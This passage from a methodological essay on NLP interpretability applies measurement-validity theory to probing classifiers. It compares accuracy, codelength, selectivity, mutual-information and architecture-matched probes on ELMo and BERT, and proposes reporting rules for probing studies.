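In this theory, a construct is something unobservable that a researcher wants to measure, and an operationalisation is a procedure that assigns it a number. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, give the example of socioeconomic status, which researchers sometimes operationalise as income. In probing, the construct is whatever it means for a layer to encode part of speech, and accuracy, codelength and selectivity are three operationalisations. A measure can be more or less valid, depending on how well it captures the construct.

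Campbell and Fiske (1959) set out two tests of validity in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. A measure has **convergent validity** if it agrees with independent measures of the same construct. Independence matters because agreement between two very similar methods shows only that a result is repeatable. A measure has **discriminant validity** if it doesn't correlate too strongly with measures of other constructs. In their classic example of failure, three tests of social intelligence correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with each other but at 0.29 to 0.40 with tests of mental alertness that used different methods, so they gave no sign that social intelligence was a separate ability.

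The measurement method itself can also produce correlations. When schoolchildren rated one another, their ratings for courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with courtesy scores from a word-association test. Campbell and Fiske therefore recommend measuring several constructs by several methods and comparing all the correlations.

For probing, convergent validity requires that two scores for the same construct rank representations in the same order. Discriminant validity requires that a score for part of speech doesn't simply track how easily a probe can identify words, or how good a layer is in general. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement is weak evidence of validity if the other measures are unvalidated. Two models that predict reoffending, for example, may agree because both count arrests instead of crimes. Accuracy, codelength and sample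 complexity usually share a probe and a set of labels, so they can also agree because of a shared flaw.

*Measurement and Fairness* also describes predictive validity, the extent to which a measure predicts relevant outcomes that are not part of it. Fine-tuning and interventions provide such outcomes, but no study has yet used them to settle which probe score is best. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same categories to language models used as judges, so the framework is already used in AI evaluation.

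### A validity check on ELMo

Voita and Titov tested ELMo on seven tasks, which provide enough data for a rough version of Campbell and Fiske's comparison. The constructs are the seven properties being probed, and the methods are the variational and online codes. Each code ranks four representations on each task: ELMo's embedding layer, its two contextual layers, and the first layer of the random encoder. The table gives the average Kendall's tau between these rankings.

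| Rankings compared | Average tau |
|---|---|
| Same task, different codes | 0.81 |
| Different tasks, different codes | 0.81 |
| Different tasks, both variational | 0.90 |
| Different tasks, both online | 0.75 |

The two codes' rankings of the representations agree well on the same task, but they agree equally well when one code is applied to tagging and the other to, say, semantic roles. On nearly every task, the two trained layers rank highest, the random encoder third and the embedding layer last. The codes would agree just as well if they measured only the general quality of a representation, so their agreement is weak evidence that they measure anything specific to the property being probed.

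The control task gives a better test, because the layers rank differently on it. Accuracy and both codes all rank ELMo's layers 1, 2, 0 on the real tags and 0, 1, 2 on the control tags. Tau is therefore 1 between measures taken on the same labels and −0.33 between measures taken on different labels. Accuracy and codelength pass both tests here, although three layers is a very small sample.

Selectivity puts the layers in the order 2, 1, 0. Its tau is 0.33 with the order on the real tags and −1 with the order on the control tags. If selectivity is meant to measure how well a layer predicts part of speech, it has poor discriminant validity, because it correlates more strongly with word identity than with part of speech. If it is meant to measure how far a layer separates the two, the correlation with word identity is intended. Campbell and Fiske make the same point about questionnaires, where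 some testers want to remove the effect of a habit of agreeing with every statement and others want to study that habit.

### One quantity: the strength of a regularity

Voita and Titov find that the variational code, which grows with a probe's size, and the online code, which grows with its need for data, give similar results. They conclude that size and need for data both reflect one quantity, the "strength of the regularity in the data".

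The best evidence for this view is that the two codes have similar lengths even though they are computed by different procedures. On the real tags, the online code is 6 to 13 percent longer than the variational code at each layer of ELMo. Voita and Titov call this agreement surprising, because Blier and Ollivier had found a large gap between the two codes on images.

However, the strength of a regularity depends on the probe used to find it. In the parity example, a linear probe can find no usable regularity in the raw bits, but a probe that solves equations modulo 2 can find a perfect one. The strength is therefore a property of the representation, the labels and the kind of probe together. If two studies use different kinds of probe, their codelengths can differ without either being wrong.

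A single total codelength can also conceal differences between layers. Suppose layer A's code takes 20 kbits for the probe and 80 for the labels, while layer B's takes 60 and 40. Both total 100 kbits. With twice as many labels and the same two probes, layer A's code takes 180 kbits and layer B's takes 140. Layer A's regularity is easier to describe, but layer B's predicts more. Using "strength" for both properties leaves their relative weight unspecified, and in a codelength that weight depends on the size of the dataset.

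The one-quantity view is therefore reasonable for the two codes if the probe is fixed and the layers are far apart. It fails for close pairs, such as ELMo's contextual layers on named entities and relations. It also doesn't extend directly to rank, nuclear norm or selectivity. With a suitable prior, a nuclear norm penalty can become the probe's part of a codelength, as Pimentel and colleagues propose. But neither the norm nor the rank includes the bits for the labels, and selectivity involves a second set of labels.

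### Many quantities, and the risk of excusing every conflict

Pimentel and colleagues take the opposite view in *Pareto Probing*. They note that over 50 years of research on model complexity in several fields has produced notions as different as the Akaike information criterion, the VC dimension and Kolmogorov complexity. They expect the choice of measure to affect how much linguistic structure a researcher finds in a network. Researchers should therefore state whether their measure describes a family of probes or one trained probe, and whether it captures capacity or bias.

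On this view, a disagreement can be informative. If an MLP can read a property from a layer and a linear probe can't, the layer probably stores it in nonlinear form. Pimentel and colleagues mention evidence that BERT encodes a word's position in the sentence along a spiral, which a linear probe captures poorly. They hope that comparing families of probes will reveal the geometry of representations as well as their content.

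The danger is that this view can excuse anything. If every score defines its own construct, no result can ever count against a score. A researcher who attributes a conflict to different constructs should have to show that the constructs really differ. Noise and accidents of the coordinates can also put two layers in opposite orders, and each possibility has its own test:

- If the reversal disappears when the researcher retrains the probes, it was noise. BERT and RoBERTa on English tagging may be such a case, since rank separates them by only 0.01.
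- If it disappears when the researcher rescales the vectors, it came from the coordinates. This could explain why norm and rank disagree about BERT and fastText in Finnish, but nobody has published the test.
- If it survives both, the scores probably measure different things. ELMo's layers 1 and 2 fit this description, because subtracting control accuracy reverses them in all ten of Voita and Titov's probe settings.

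The second test requires deciding which changes of coordinates should make no difference. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proposes that affine changes should make none. This is sensible for studying what a newly trained probe could read, since training can adjust the probe's weights to the new coordinates. But the next layer of the network has fixed weights and can't adjust to rescaled vectors, so a researcher who wants to know what that layer can read may have good reason to keep the original scale.

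Some disputes about probe complexity are about what "encode" means. Jacobs and Wallach similarly argue that people who appear to disagree about fairness formulas often disagree about what fairness is. Belinkov notes that probing papers use words such as "quality", "readability" and "usability" without defining them precisely. Experiments cannot show whether selectivity or codelength is the right measure of an undefined property.

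### Are easy tasks to blame?

A third explanation is that the measures are sound but the tasks are too easy. When a lookup table tags 86 percent of English words correctly, representations can differ little in accuracy, so small differences between measures can change their ranking. Pimentel and colleagues recommend dependency parsing instead, where contextual models have a larger lead. Repeated items in test sets also help probes that only memorise.

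This explains where some reversals occur, but the differences between the definitions remain on harder tasks. Finding a word's grammatical head is harder than tagging the word, yet with an MLP probe, accuracy on that task is still higher for ELMo's layer 1 and selectivity is higher for layer 2. Accuracy and codelength can also rank the two representations in the parity example differently, even though that example has no shortcut for a lookup table to exploit.

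Harder tasks also give researchers more ways to define and limit a probe's complexity, because parsing needs a more elaborate probe than tagging. Parsing is also a different construct from tagging, so even if contextual models lead on parsing, the surprising results on tagging could still be right. Belinkov adds that researchers have hardly studied how the size and composition of the probing dataset affect results, so nobody knows how many reversals better datasets would remove.

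### The case for unlimited probes

Pimentel and colleagues recommend in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that researchers stop limiting probe complexity, which would be the simplest way to end arguments about it. If probing estimates mutual information, it measures one precisely defined construct, and researchers don't have to choose a cap, a prior or a tolerance.

The drawback is that all layers then tie, and the proof is short. Let $S$ be a sentence, $h(S)$ a layer's vectors for it, and $Z$ the tag of one of its words. Then

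$$I(S;Z) \;\ge\; I(h(S);Z) \;\ge\; I(S;Z)$$

The first inequality holds because the network computes the vectors from the sentence, and computation can't add information. The second holds if different sentences always produce different vectors, since one could then, in principle, recover the sentence from the vectors. The first and last quantities are the same, so all three are equal.

Every sentence plausibly has its own vectors. A single vector of 768 numbers at 32 bits each can hold 24,576 bits, far more than the 312 bits needed at most to specify a sentence of 20 words from a vocabulary of 50,000. Rounding could still give two sentences the same vectors.

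In practice, the estimates rank representations, sometimes in an order that should be impossible in theory. In Turkish, the best of 50 probes left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the tag with BERT and 0.23 bits with fastText, although BERT's vectors must contain at least as much information as fastText's. The estimates therefore depend on how easily a probe can learn from each representation, which this approach was meant to exclude.

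The argument is sound as a definition of information. It shows that if every sentence has its own vectors at both layers, a higher probe score for layer 1 can't mean that layer 1 contains more information in total. But the argument can't replace complexity limits, because without them the layers get the same score.

### Matching the probe to the model

Three of the same researchers later accepted that probing makes sense only with some limit on the probe, and proposed basing that limit on the network's architecture. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) recommends giving a probe the same structure as the part of the network that takes the representation as input. The linear probe is a special case of this principle, because the last step of many networks is a linear map followed by a softmax.

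They applied the principle to attention heads, the only parts of a transformer that combine information from different words. A head gives each pair of words $i$ and $j$ a weight

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big((K h_i)^\top Q h_j\big)}{\sum_{j'} \exp\big((K h_i)^\top Q h_{j'}\big)}$$

where $K$ and $Q$ are learned matrices. Their probe has the same form and size as a head in the model, but it learns new matrices from sentences with known grammatical structure. It scores a possible dependency tree by multiplying the weights of its links, then divides by the total score of all possible trees to get a probability. This probability gives the usable information about the tree, in bits.

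They estimate that an English sentence contains 31.2 bits of information about its tree. The probe extracts at most 28.0 bits from BERT, 27.7 from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa, and far less from an untrained network. They also tried a more restricted probe with $K = Q$, which resembles the structural probes of earlier studies and gives the pair $i, j$ the same raw score as $j, i$. This probe extracted no more than 23 bits in English, so the restriction alone hides at least 5 bits that an attention head could use.

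These results agree with the parsing hypervolumes in *Pareto Probing*, which measure complexity by memorisation and also rank RoBERTa last of the three models. This is modest convergent evidence, since both studies used the same models and the same collection of treebanks.

The principle's main attraction is that it gives a reason for the limit on the probe. A researcher who caps the rank at 10 can rarely explain why the cap isn't 12, but the size of an attention head is a fact about the network. However, a transformer block also contains an MLP, and a property that is easy for the MLP to read may be hard for a single head, so the ranking of two layers could depend on which component sets the limit. Several heads working together might also extract more than any one of them, so the result is an upper limit for one head and not for the whole layer.

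A component also might not use information that it could read. When Pimentel and colleagues took the weights from BERT's own heads instead of training new ones, none of the heads closely resembled a dependency tree. They leave open whether BERT uses this syntactic information, perhaps spread over several heads. Matching the architecture defines "usable" precisely, but showing that the model uses the information requires an intervention.

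### When does a disagreement refute a measure?

If two scores rank a pair of layers in opposite orders by more than their noise, at least one is wrong if both are supposed to measure the same construct. If they are supposed to measure different constructs, both can be right, and the conflict refutes only claims that rank the layers without saying which construct the ranking is about.

The claim that layer 1 encodes part of speech better than layer 2 can mean at least three things for ELMo. Voita and Titov tested all three with one MLP architecture on the Penn Treebank.

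| Precise claim | Evidence, layer 1 and layer 2 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The variational code for the training tags is shorter with layer 1 | 85 and 103 kbits | True |
| The probe's lead over its control accuracy is larger on layer 1 | 5.6 and 7.9 points | False |
| The probe tags more test words correctly from layer 1 | 97.48 and 97.31 percent with one seed, 97.38 and 97.48 with another | Unsettled |

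The accuracy gaps are about 96 test words in one direction and 57 in the other, out of 56,684. Running more seeds could settle the third claim without affecting the other two. A fourth interpretation, that layer 1 contains more total information about the tags, is false if every sentence has its own vectors at both layers.

Some of the disagreements do reveal an error. On coreference, the variational code ranks a random encoder above ELMo's trained layer 2, and the online code reverses the order. Voita and Titov present the codes as estimates of the same quantity, so either at least one estimate is wrong for this pair or the codes measure different quantities. We can't tell which from the conflict alone, although poor training of the variational probe is the likely cause.

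Testing a single measure can also reveal flaws. Doubling every vector in a layer adds no information, but it can halve the nuclear norm of the probe, so the norm doesn't measure only the layer's content. Appending a word's identity to its vector can't make the tags harder to predict, but it can lower selectivity, so selectivity doesn't measure how well a layer predicts the tags. These tests are more decisive than comparing scores from different measures, because the right answer is known in advance.

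### Reporting rules

Each of the failures so far suggests something that a probing study should report or do.

| Rule | Mistake it prevents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Name the score, the probe and any cap, prior or tolerance | Treating answers to different questions as a contradiction | Codelength and selectivity on ELMo's layers 1 and 2 |
| Report the loss at several training sizes | Generalising an order that holds at only one size | The autoencoder has the lowest loss with 60 digit images and the highest with 31,936 |
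| Give both parts of a difference or a total | Crediting a layer for a change in its control | Layer 2's lead in selectivity comes from the control tags |
| Put vectors on a common scale, or explain why not | Mistaking the size of the vectors for their content | XLNet's small embedding vectors receive large mixing weights |
| Retrain with several seeds and treat small gaps as ties | Counting noise as a reversal | ELMo's accuracies change order with the seed |
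| Include an untrained network and a word-identity baseline | Crediting training or context for what the words alone reveal | A lookup table tags 86 percent of English words |
| Add a property that should give a different order | Mistaking general quality for a specific property | Most of ELMo's seven tasks give the same order |
| Intervene before claiming that the model uses a property | Assuming that whatever a probe can read is in use | Removing phrase boundaries slightly improves BERT's predictions of visible words |

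The rules don't all apply to every study. A study that compares only the plain accuracy of two layers needs several seeds but no prior or tolerance. Belinkov likewise advises matching the method to the goal, with a complexity measure for studying how easily information can be extracted and an intervention for studying whether the network uses it. One untrained network may be too few, since random networks vary; *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) used 100.

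Reporting many scores lets a researcher emphasise whichever one gives the preferred order. If two layers were equal and five independent scores each favoured one of them at random, the scores would disagree 15 times in 16, and the researcher could then find support for either layer. Probe scores aren't independent, so the real chance of disagreement is lower, but the remedy is still to choose the main score before seeing the results and report the others as checks.

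Following the rules also takes a lot of computing. Voita and Titov's online code requires training ten probes per layer. With five seeds and both real and control labels, that makes 100 probes per layer, or 3,200 for a 32-layer model. It takes less computing to measure every layer once and repeat the full procedure only for the pairs on which a conclusion depends.
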